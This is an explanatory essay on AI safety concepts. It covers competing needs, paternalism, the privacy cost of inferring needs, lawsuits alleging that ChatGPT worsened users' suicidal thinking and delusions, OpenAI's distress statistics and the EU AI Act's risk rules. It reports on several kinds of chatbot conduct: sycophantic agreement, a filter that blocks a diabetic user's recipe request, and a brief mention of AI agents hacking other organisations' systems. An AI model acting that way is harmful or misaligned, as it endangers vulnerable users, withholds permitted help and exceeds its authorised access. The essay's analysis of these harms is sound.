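Two people can have critical needs that one system can't meet at the same time. Suppose an app assigns the same shared taxi to a blind passenger with a guide dog and to someone with a dangerous allergy to dogs. If both needs are hard constraints, these two passengers can't share a ride.

Comparing the three marks often helps. Both passengers need to travel, but neither needs this particular taxi, so the app can send a second one. If only one taxi is available, it matters who can wait without serious harm. But an app that always makes blind passengers wait would create the kind of pattern that Koopman and Widen want to count as a risk in its own right.

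Some conflicts in public services can't be solved by adding resources. Claimants need to be able to contest a decision, and the ombudsman needs information to help them. But de Troya and colleagues acknowledge that the city can't publish everything, partly because Avola's decisions depend on sensitive personal data. Limited disclosure can help claimants contest decisions while protecting privacy. The city could publish the number of wrongful refusals, which would help the ombudsman without exposing anyone. For a particular case, it could show the file only to the claimant and whoever represents them.

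Sometimes no such solution exists, and someone has to decide whose need comes first. The marks make that decision easier to explain, but they don't determine who should make it. The law partly settles whose need comes first by listing interests that deserve protection, as the EU AI Act does with health, safety and fundamental rights.

### Needs that nobody voices

People who most need protection may be the least likely to ask for it. A claimant who doesn't speak the language well may not know that a refusal was wrong. Others get used to going without and stop complaining. If the city counts complaints to find errors, it will find the fewest where people have given up.

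De Troya and colleagues suggest involving ombudsmen and civil society organisations, who already speak for such people, have seen many cases and know how to read official documents. But the people they know best are those who came to them for help, and their work gives them their own priorities. The ombudsman's staff in the study, for example, said they care more about how a citizen is affected than about how the system works.

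Records can reveal needs that nobody reports. A three-year-old won't tell anyone that grandmother's pills are within reach, but hospital records show when a child has swallowed them. For welfare, the city could have an experienced caseworker recheck a random sample of refused claims each year. The sample would include people who never complained but miss those who were too discouraged to apply. To find that second group, the city would have to ask outside its own files.

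### Paternalism

Wiggins's test applies regardless of what a person wants. This helps protect people who don't know about a danger, but it can also override those who understand the danger and accept it. For example, if an adult with diabetes asks a chatbot for a birthday cake recipe, a filter that treats steady blood sugar as a hard constraint might block the request, even though the user knows the risk better than the chatbot does and has decided to have one slice.

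Doyal and Gough would answer that autonomy is also a basic need, so overriding a person's informed choice protects their health but undermines their autonomy. The chatbot can respect both needs by giving the recipe and stating how much sugar a slice contains.

Designers can exclude knowingly reckless acts from the behaviour the safety filter has to guard against. The filter then has to make sure the person is informed, but doesn't have to stop them. This works for a competent adult who puts only themselves at risk, but it gives little guidance when the chatbot has reason to doubt the user's judgement.

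Welfare offices face a similar choice. A city could pay rent directly to landlords to protect claimants from eviction. But then a parent who had agreed with the landlord to pay a week late could no longer use the money to buy a child's winter coat first. The city could instead make direct payment optional and explain it to people who are behind on rent. That would protect fewer people from eviction than a compulsory scheme, but it would leave the decision to the claimants, who know their own circumstances.

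### The privacy cost of inferring needs

Of the four sources, need reading intrudes most on privacy, because the AI has to observe someone over time and draw conclusions they haven't shared. Some of these conclusions will be wrong, especially about rare conditions. Suppose 1 in 100 users has an eating disorder, and a chatbot detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users:

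Correctly flagged: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900

Wrongly flagged: 99,000 × 0.05 = 4,950

Only 900 of the 5,850 people flagged, about 15%, have the disorder. If the company stores these results, it holds a sensitive guess about everyone it flagged. The guess is wrong for nearly 5,000 of them, and the 900 who have the disorder may not have wanted anyone to know.

Correct guesses can be dangerous too. Bajcsy and Fisac warn that someone could use a better understanding of how people and AI influence each other to manipulate users' decisions. For example, if a bank listed people who find it hard to resist risky investments so that it could protect them, a fraudster could use the same list to find them.

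One reply is that an AI can use a guess as a reason to ask. If the chatbot suspects that a user is avoiding a topic, it can offer to talk about something else without recording why. Google has begun to measure something similar in robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether an AI asks a person to step in when it is uncertain. But a question about eating disorders can offend or upset someone, and 85% of the people asked in the example above would have no such disorder.

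An AI can meet many needs without identifying who has them. A chatbot that always says "use a microwave-safe bowl" protects the child who doesn't know about metal, and everyone else only has to read a slightly longer sentence. A recipe that names its allergens protects people with allergies. This approach is less useful when protecting one person takes something important from others. A chatbot that never discussed food and weight might protect some users with eating disorders, but it would fail people who need to change their diet for medical reasons.

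## Chatbots and people in distress: whether psychological harm makes a system unsafe

A chatbot affects people only through words, so any harm it does depends on what someone thinks, feels or decides after reading them. Since 2025, families have sued OpenAI over relatives who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and other users have sued over delusions. Safety engineers have traditionally focused on injury and property damage, and more recently on the environment. They disagree about how much psychological harm should count, and about which other harms would also have to count if it did.

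### What the lawsuits allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon discussed suicidal thoughts with it. After his death, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They accuse the company of selling a defective product that gave a minor information about suicide, and of failing to warn parents about known dangers, according to Thubron in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*.

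OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its court filing, the company blames the harm at least partly on his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the chatbot, and notes that its terms of service prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. It also claims that Raine told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and had asked people around him for help, without success. The family's lawyer replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in "the very way it was programmed to act". The chat logs are under seal, so outsiders can't check either account.

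The claim that psychological harm from a chatbot was unforeseeable is hard to defend in engineering terms, because under ISO/IEC Guide 51 suppliers should plan for misuse that follows from predictable human behaviour. Confiding in a chatbot that always answers is highly predictable behaviour for a lonely teenager. Courts have their own rules on foreseeability, however, and may reach a different conclusion.

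A more recent complaint comes from the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives their account. For almost three years, he used ChatGPT only occasionally, for things like homework and hiking routes. In January 2026 he asked it whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents allege that over the next three months it steered him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. They also allege that, 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and that OpenAI didn't alert them.

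According to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), the claim is that ChatGPT led him into such conversations "unprompted", but in LBCI's version they began with his own question. A court would have to read the logs to determine which account is right.

Not every case involves a death. IT-Online reports that two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them psychotic. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder claims that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

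In February 2026, a court combined several of these cases into a single proceeding in California, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). By October, at least 13 lawsuits concerned GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model that OpenAI has since retired, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The Journal also linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to extended ChatGPT conversations in 2025, though such links don't establish a cause. There are no reports of a verdict so far, so the accounts above remain allegations.

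An engineer can ask which change to the system would have made the outcome less likely without deciding whether OpenAI is liable, which is a matter for the court. That question remains open even if everything OpenAI claims about Raine's earlier life is true, because people who are already at risk are the ones a safeguard should protect.

### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of serious trouble. The last column below applies those rates to the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in February 2026.

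| Sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | Users in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.35 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

Some people are counted in more than one row, so the rows can't be added to get a total. OpenAI also warns that these conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can shift the results considerably. Its detection system can't find a useful share of the real cases without also producing some false alarms.

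The first two rows estimate how many people are in distress while using ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. Many of these people would have been in distress anyway, and some may have felt better afterwards. To separate these groups, researchers would need to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) blames the gap in knowledge largely on the secrecy of the companies that have the data.

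OpenAI published the estimates together with an improved model. It estimated that the rate of responses falling short of its own guidelines on suicide and self-harm had dropped by 65% in real use. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about the same subject and found that it gave 52% fewer undesired answers. But the clinicians who rated such answers agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time, so reducing undesired answers is a much less precise target than a limit of 4,000 milligrams.

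### Why the conversation is the unit

A reviewer who saw each answer in the Habib case separately would presumably have stopped at the direct question about suicide. But by the family's account, that question came about three months after the first one about Stoicism, and an explanation of Nietzsche is harmless in most conversations. The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei, whom Mills Rodrigo interviewed, uses the term "relational drift" for how people who use a chatbot for everything else gradually begin to ask it for advice about their lives.

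OpenAI says that recognising risk that becomes clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signs can be subtle and spread over many ordinary messages. It has tested "safety summaries" meant to help, and in everyday chats users had no meaningful preference between responses made with and without them.

Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. In October 2025, OpenAI tested models on long conversations in which someone asks for self-harm instructions, and reported that its updated model remained safe more reliably than before. A year later, according to Digital Trends, OpenAI reported that about 99% of its newer models' responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm followed its safety policies, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

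These percentages are rates per response. In a conversation with 300 responses, 86% compliance means 42 responses that break the policy, and 99% means three. That is a large improvement, but a single bad response may be enough to harm someone in a crisis. In practice, failures probably cluster, so that most long conversations have none and a few have many.

Independent tests have had similar results. The company Mpathic tested six models with 300 role-played conversations about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long and designed by a team of 50 licensed clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models generally handled explicit risk better than unclear cases. Digital Trends mentions two studies that found newer ChatGPT models safer than GPT-4o or less likely to reinforce delusions. However, a 15-turn test is very short compared with three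 months of conversation, and the Habib conversations took place after OpenAI's improvements of October 2025.

Chatbots can also fail outside long conversations. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, with separate written cases. The service showed crisis alerts inconsistently, even when a user described a specific plan for self-harm, according to *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health). Developers can find and fix such failures with ordinary output tests.

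An even longer conversation came to light after Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old policy analyst, died in February 2025. She had exchanged nearly 1,800 pages with a ChatGPT persona called Harry, which she used as a therapist. Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents, who chose not to sue, did not know how bad things were, and neither did her best friend or her human therapist. In Leveson's terms, the people who could have acted got no feedback, because the information stayed in the chat whether Harry's replies were good or bad.

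### Unacceptable to whom?

In *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024), Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, proposes this definition: "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". It is close to the definition in Guide 51, but Habli explains each part with AI in mind. "Use" includes the people and institutions around the software, such as a hospital that relies on it because of a staff shortage. "Caused" covers indirect influence, such as advice to a doctor who then makes the decision, so the definition also covers a chatbot's effect on someone's state of mind.

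Habli then asks to whom a risk is unacceptable, and in light of what other considerations. He considers this a social question, so he wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to help answer it.

Since September 2025, OpenAI has offered safety notifications to parents who link their account to a teenager's. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that these safeguards did not work as intended. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media made this assessment in October 2026 after its tests found failures in five key areas.

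Most parents would probably agree with that verdict. But a teenager who is afraid of their parents might accept a higher risk in return for privacy, and might stop confiding in anything that reports to them. Mills Rodrigo cites a government study in which 18.1% of American adolescents had a major depressive episode in 2023, and 40% of those got no treatment. An untreated teenager may have nobody to talk to except an imperfect chatbot. That doesn't excuse missing a crisis, but it is a reason against making chatbots end the conversation as soon as someone mentions being sad.

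### Psychological harm in, systemic harm out

Habli's definition does not specify which harms count. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), a draft that Habli co-wrote, proposes that safety should cover psychological as well as physical harm. It proposes that AI ethics should deal with systemic harm, meaning damage to whole communities or institutions, such as entrenched discrimination or the erosion of democracy.

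Safety engineers already give some thought to people's mental states, mostly to prevent physical harm. For example, they simplify a cockpit display because an overloaded pilot may crash. Fearnley and colleagues want engineers to prevent psychological harm for its own sake. They cite social media regulation as a precedent, since Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological".

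Some of their examples involve an obviously bad output. Google's Gemini, for instance, answered a question about American households with a stream of abuse that ended by telling the user to die. In another example, people could be harmed without any bad output. Dora, an automated assistant in Britain's health service, holds routine consultations with patients by telephone. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians, who aren't the ones talking to it, see only the difficult cases and may burn out sooner.

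Fearnley and colleagues exclude systemic harm mainly for a practical reason. Systemic harms develop slowly and indirectly, and they depend on politics, culture and the economy, so the researchers see no workable way to include them in a risk assessment. Psychological harm, by contrast, can be assessed through health records, distress questionnaires and clinical examinations. Fearnley and colleagues also worry that a discipline responsible for every undesirable outcome would be overloaded and its central concept would become vague.

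This argument is good, but it doesn't separate the two kinds of harm as cleanly as Fearnley and colleagues suggest. The harm alleged in the Habib case also developed slowly and indirectly, and family, school and temperament can all influence a teenager's state of mind. Some discrimination, on the other hand, is easy to measure. A tester can send a hiring program the same application under different names and count the rejections. If the test is whether existing methods can handle a harm, this kind of discrimination passes more easily than emotional dependence does. Fearnley and colleagues could reply that a biased hiring program is only one part of an unjust structure, which safety engineers can't assess, but the engineers could still deal with the program.

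Their definition of psychological harm deliberately covers any emotional or mental suffering or distress, from brief frustration to a new mental illness. They reject a higher threshold, such as a diagnosis, because it would miss much of what users experience. A chatbot that annoys people can still be safe, since only an unacceptable risk makes a system unsafe. Whether a chatbot is safe therefore depends mostly on which risks count as unacceptable. The features of a critical need (severe, hard to undo, without a substitute) could help decide that, because they separate an irritating answer from a suicidal crisis.

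### One conversation in a bow-tie diagram

Fearnley and colleagues use bow-tie analysis to show how risk assessment could include psychological harm. Engineers draw a diagram shaped like a bow tie, with an undesired event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. They place preventive controls between the causes and the event, and reactive controls between the event and the consequences.

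In one example, the event is a toxic output from a chatbot. One cause is that the developer doesn't monitor the system enough. Having testers try to provoke such outputs is a preventive control, and limiting how much someone can interact with the chatbot is a reactive one.

In a hypothetical case, a student asks a chatbot for help with essays. Over six weeks, the conversations move later into the night. She mentions that she is tired of everything, and later that she no longer sees her friends. One night she writes that her family would be better off without her. The chatbot kindly tells her that it is always there for her, and they go back to the essay.

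A diagram with "toxic output" as its central event would miss this conversation, which contains no toxic output. The analyst has to choose an event that can happen to the whole system, such as "the student is in a crisis and nobody who can help knows about it".

| Cause | Preventive control |
|---|---|
| The chatbot assesses each message separately | A running summary of earlier signs of risk |
| Talking to the chatbot has replaced talking to friends | The chatbot encourages her to contact people and suggests breaks |
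| The developer tested only short conversations | Simulated conversations that last for weeks |

| Consequence | Reactive control |
|---|---|
| Her condition gets worse without treatment | The chatbot asks whether she is safe and offers a crisis line; in the United States, anyone in crisis can call or text 988 |
| She is in immediate danger | Someone she has chosen beforehand receives an alert |

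More detailed versions of the diagram include escalation factors, which are conditions under which a control stops working. For example, the student may never have chosen a contact, or the contact may be asleep.

A diagram doesn't show how well the controls work. Suppose 1,000 users reach this point, the chatbot detects 900 of the crises, and a separate monitor catches 80% of the rest, leaving 20 people without help. If the monitor relies on the same explicit phrases as the chatbot, it will miss mostly the same people, and the number will stay close to 100. Mpathic's results make this a realistic worry, since the models handled subtle cues worst. The developer would have to base the monitor on different evidence, such as changes in when and how often the student writes, which means watching her more closely.

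### How far "safety" has stretched

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes how the meaning of "safe" has changed, without judging which definition is right. It borrows the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to widen in meaning over time. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. The word later expanded to include milder acts, which Haslam calls vertical creep, and new settings such as workplaces and the internet, which he calls horizontal creep.

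Fearnley and Habli start from the engineering definition of safety, which is freedom from unacceptable risk to health, property and the environment. They find that in AI safety the term has widened downwards to include people's emotional wellbeing, and sideways to include systemic injustice and human extinction.

Their starting point already included death and severe psychological injury, so the suicides in the lawsuits need no new definition of safety, and the alleged psychoses probably don't either. The unfamiliar part is that the alleged harm came about through conversation. The dispute over creep concerns milder effects, such as the emotional attachment in the third row of OpenAI's estimates, which may be harmless for many users.

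Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in the wider meaning of "safe". Analysts look at more of a system's effects and at how those effects combine. And because "safe" no longer has an obvious meaning, whoever writes a safety case has to specify which harms it covers and for whom. The wider meaning also has drawbacks. The field has split into camps that argue about priorities, and a company may present a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. If everything is a safety issue, the word is no longer useful for guiding anyone's work. Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

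In *What is AI safety? What do we want it to be?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI should count as AI safety, so that people judge each project on its merits. On this view, a psychologist who studies dependence on chatbots belongs in the field as much as an engineer who studies runaway AI. Fearnley and Habli cite the paper's point that the field's boundaries matter because they influence what researchers read, whom they work with and how others evaluate their work.

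Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson also want "safe" to have a wide meaning, for a more political reason. They write, in a 2023 Science article that Fearnley and Habli quote, that people use unchecked digital technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and that making AI safe includes reducing those risks. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, objected to a similar widening at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, where he thought "safety" had come to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

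Fearnley and colleagues treat safety as one part of ethics, necessary but not sufficient, and don't regard systemic harm as less important. Their disagreement with Lazar and Nelson is partly about the consequences of calling something a safety problem. In many industries, a safety problem can stop a product from being sold, whereas an ethical problem may lead only to a statement of principles. Someone who cares about discrimination therefore has good reason to want it called a safety problem until ethical problems can have comparable consequences.

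Others reserve the word "safe" for the absence of catastrophe. Fearnley and Habli cite a study of the AI safety community, whose members were generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events, and the European Network for AI Safety, which speaks of safeguarding humanity from AI that nobody can control. A serious argument for this usage is that humanity can't recover from extinction, so even a small probability of it may deserve more attention than many smaller harms. 'A word that covers both rude answers and extinction also doesn't help people set priorities.

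If "safe" only means posing no threat to civilisation, a chatbot could contribute to hundreds of deaths a year and still be safe. Few people outside the field would use the word that way, and a parent who reads that a product has passed its safety tests would misunderstand the claim. "Catastrophic risk" already describes the narrower concern, so people who care most about it lose little by using that term.

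### Accidents and attacks

A last way to limit the term is by intent. Habli explains that engineers treat unintended harm as a safety accident and malicious harm as a security event. Some intended harm is neither, such as a surgeon's incision, which the expected benefit justifies.

Separating accidents from security problems works well for a hospital computer, where a software error and a break-in need different specialists. It works less well for a chatbot that agrees too readily with its users, such as one that confirms a user's belief that the neighbours are spying on them. If a frightened user then has a breakdown, that is an accident, whereas an attack on the neighbours by a user who was planning one is a security matter. The chatbot has the same flaw in both cases, and the developer may not be able to tell the two users apart until late in the conversation.

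Suicide doesn't fit easily into either category. The person may intend the harm, but they have no malice and usually no clear, settled wish to die, so calling it misuse wrongly treats them as an attacker. The company's intentions don't fit either category well. The Habib family's lawyers allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximise engagement, which, if true, would be a deliberate choice with a harmful side effect.

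Distinguishing incidents by intent is still useful for deciding who investigates them, but less useful for designing safeguards. OpenAI's work on risk that builds up over a conversation, for example, covers both self-harm and harm to others.

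## The EU AI Act: health, safety and fundamental rights as the protected list

The EU AI Act of 2024 protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The fundamental rights come from the EU's Charter and include privacy, non-discrimination and access to a court. A company must therefore consider discrimination in the same analysis as injuries, whatever its view of the dispute among researchers over systemic harm.

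Apart from banning a few practices, the Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, but these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as welfare, recruitment and emergency calls, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

### Risk, safety component and serious incident

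The Act defines risk almost exactly as Guide 51 does, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The official list of definitions, the European Commission's *Article 3*, has no entry for "harm" or "safety". A recital, one of the introductory passages that help courts interpret the Act, mentions physical, psychological, societal and economic harm.

A safety component is a part of a product or AI system that has a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. AI used as a safety component is high-risk if the product also needs an independent safety check. Since the 2026 amendment, a part has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, determines that purpose. AI used only for convenience or efficiency isn't a safety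 component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, AI that detects a person between closing lift doors is a safety component, but AI that decides which lift to send to which floor usually isn't.

The words "failure or malfunctioning" give the Act a weakness that ISO 26262 also has. A program that schedules an industrial press can raise the risk to workers without failing, so it probably isn't a safety component under the Act.

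A serious incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" means that a provider can't escape the definition by pointing out that a person made the final decision. A breach of rights is the only listed outcome that doesn't have to be serious.

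### System, output or model

| Part of the Act | What it judges |
|---|---|
| Risk management | The system in its intended use and foreseeable misuse, with data from actual use |
| Human oversight | Whether the people using the system can control it |
| Safety component | The AI's role in a product |
| Serious incident | What happened to people, property, infrastructure or the environment |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, from 2 December 2026 | The system's outputs and the safeguards against them |
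| Systemic risk | The capabilities of a general-purpose model |

The ban on sexual images is based on what a system outputs because the images themselves cause the harm. It covers systems built to make such images, as well as systems that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards.

Only the rules on systemic risk are based on the model alone. They apply to models as capable as the most advanced ones, and the Act presumes a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models have to assess and reduce large-scale dangers and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission in summer 2026 after their models had hacked into other organisations' systems, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

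None of these rules clearly covers the painkiller case. A general-purpose chatbot that sometimes answers questions about medicines is not on the list of high-risk uses, though it might come under the rules for medical devices if a company sold it as a medical adviser. The model behind the chatbot may carry systemic risk, but the duties attached to that risk concern cyber-attacks and chemical weapons more than one person's dose.

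For some other uses, the line between high-risk and ordinary resembles the line between needs and wants. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) call a private service essential if people need it to participate fully in society or improve their standard of living. The first criterion, participation in society, is close to Doyal and Gough's test. Under the Commission's definition, software that scores people's credit for a mortgage or an electricity contract is high-risk, but software that does so only for premium credit cards or holiday loans is not.

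### A tool that ranks emergency calls

The European Emergency Number Association (EENA) notes in *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* that the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that "establish priority" in sending out emergency services. A tool that listens to emergency calls and ranks them by urgency for a dispatcher would be an example.

The dispatcher's final say doesn't change this. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the draft guidelines, human involvement is a requirement for high-risk systems and doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. One of the European Commission's examples is a tool that flags welfare applications for possible fraud. A case handler assesses each flagged claim, but the flag alone can delay a payment, just as a low rank can delay an ambulance.

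The draft exempts some supporting tools, such as software that translates welfare applications. The exemption would be harder to justify for software that translates emergency calls, because a dispatcher who doesn't speak the caller's language has to act on the first translation, while a welfare officer can ask for a second.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, using an iterative process much like the one in Guide 51. The obvious danger is that the tool ranks a call about a heart attack below one about a sprained ankle. If this happens more often to callers with a foreign accent, the provider has to address discrimination as well as the risk to health. Foreseeable misuse includes a dispatcher following the ranking without listening to the callers. The provider must also consider children, who may describe an emergency calmly or leave out the most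 important fact.

The provider must reduce these risks until the remaining risk, both for each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't specify who judges this. For emergency tools, no independent body has to check the system before release, so in practice the provider decides, although authorities can inspect its work later.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The provider's analysis therefore leaves out a shortage of ambulances, although the shortage determines how much harm a low rank does. A public control room must itself assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses the tool. The assessment must describe who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the tool and what happens if something goes wrong.

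Under Article 14, the provider must design the tool so that the dispatcher can understand its limits, notice when it behaves strangely, stay aware of the temptation to trust it too much, disregard or reverse a ranking, and stop the tool safely. The control room must choose people with the necessary training and authority for this role.

A dispatcher may have these powers but lack the time to use them on a busy night. If a storm leaves 20 calls at the bottom of the list and each takes 90 seconds to check, the dispatcher needs half an hour to check them all for one that the tool misjudged. The provider could help by marking calls that the tool ranked with low confidence, and the control room could have a second person listen to a sample of low-ranked calls. The operator of the Tempe test car could also override the software at any time but did not prevent the crash, so a test of oversight has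 to measure how often people catch mistakes.

These rules may not apply to existing tools for some years. If a provider releases a tool before 2 December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, the provider and a public control room that uses the tool have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

### Which outcomes count as incidents

The provider has to report serious incidents to a national authority. Jones Walker (2025), a law firm, gives deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the type and severity. The limit for a death is 10 days. The control room has to tell the provider as soon as it identifies a serious incident.

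The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a wider set of definitions in May 2024. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI directly or indirectly leads to harm. Its list of harms covers people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights, labour and intellectual property rights, property, communities and the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident. This meaning of "hazard" differs from those in Guide 51 and system safety, and it includes what engineers call a near miss.

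| What happens in the example | EU AI Act | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| A man with a heart attack gets a low rank, waits too long and dies | Serious incident | Incident, of the serious kind |
| The tool ranks callers from an ethnic minority lower, in breach of EU law, but nobody is injured | Serious incident | Incident |
| A child with a broken finger waits an extra hour in pain | Probably not a serious incident | Incident |
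| A stroke gets a low rank, but the dispatcher notices in time | Not a serious incident | Hazard |
| People in one district stop trusting the emergency number | Not a serious incident by itself | Incident, if this harms the community |

The clearest difference between the two lists is that only the OECD's includes communities. The OECD also names labour and intellectual property rights, but this matters less because the EU's Charter protects fair working conditions and intellectual property. The thresholds matter more in practice. The OECD counts minor injuries and near misses because it wants to learn from patterns, while the Act, which makes companies report under threat of fines, sets a higher threshold. But an authority that hears only about deaths may not learn of the hundred strokes that were ranked too low and that dispatchers caught in time. A separate duty to inform authorities about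 dangerous systems could apply before anyone is hurt, though one corrected ranking would be unlikely to trigger it.

The European Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents and a reporting template in September 2025, and tried to align them with the OECD's work. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026. The start date of the reporting duty is also confusing. An unofficial copy of the law, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, gives 2 August 2026, and the amending law didn't postpone it. But the duty applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so a provider could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report before then.

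### From engineering standards to legal compliance

The Act doesn't explain how to test a ranking tool or how many errors are acceptable. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply much of the technical detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write each standard, checks it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, though authorities can challenge that presumption. A provider may use another method but has to show that it meets the requirements.

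For AI in regulated products, who checks the system can also depend on standards. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it also follows harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for the system.

The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have been developing a standard on AI risk management, draft prEN 18228. They couldn't simply adopt the existing international guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, because it treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. By that definition, a lawsuit against the provider is a risk even if no caller was harmed, whereas the Act addresses harm to the caller. The European Union gives delays in the standards as one reason for postponing the Act's duties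 for high-risk systems.

### Fundamental rights on a scale of probability and severity

Because the Act uses one definition of risk for everything it protects, a provider has to estimate how likely and how severe a violation of rights would be. This method comes from work on injuries and is hard to apply to rights.

Suppose 2,000 calls a year concern a cardiac arrest. In 1,800 of them the caller speaks the local language fluently, and the tool ranks 1% of these calls too low. It does the same to 4% of the other 200:

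1,800 × 0.01 + 200 × 0.04 = 18 + 8 = 26

An update halves the error rate for fluent speakers and changes nothing for the rest:

1,800 × 0.005 + 200 × 0.04 = 9 + 8 = 17

With the update, nine more patients get the right priority each year, and no group is worse off. But callers who aren't fluent used to be four times as likely as other callers to be ranked too low, and now they are eight times as likely. The update is clearly better for health but may be worse for equal treatment, and multiplying probability by severity doesn't show how to weigh the two against each other.

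The scale is still worth using. It makes the provider look for violations before release, whereas a court usually hears about them afterwards. Some violations are easy to count, as the error rates above show. EU data protection law already requires companies to consider the likelihood and severity of risks to people's rights. Courts also weigh most rights against other interests, so comparing harms with benefits isn't new to them.

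The main objection is that rights exist partly to protect individuals from such comparisons. A caller who waits longer because of her accent has suffered discrimination even if this happens to only one caller in 10,000. Severity is also hard to grade when the harm isn't physical. If a recording of a woman reporting her violent husband leaks, the damage depends on who hears it. The provider also assigns the grade itself and has an interest in keeping it low.

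"Acceptable" doesn't have to mean permitted, because discrimination law still applies to a system whose remaining risk the provider has accepted. This weakens the objection. A provider can use probability and severity to decide which problem to fix first, while separate limits protect each group. For example, a control room might require that no group's error rate be more than twice another's. The tool in the example would fail this test both before and after the update. But the provider could pass it by making the tool worse for fluent speakers, which would help nobody, so the control room would also need to limit each group's error rate.
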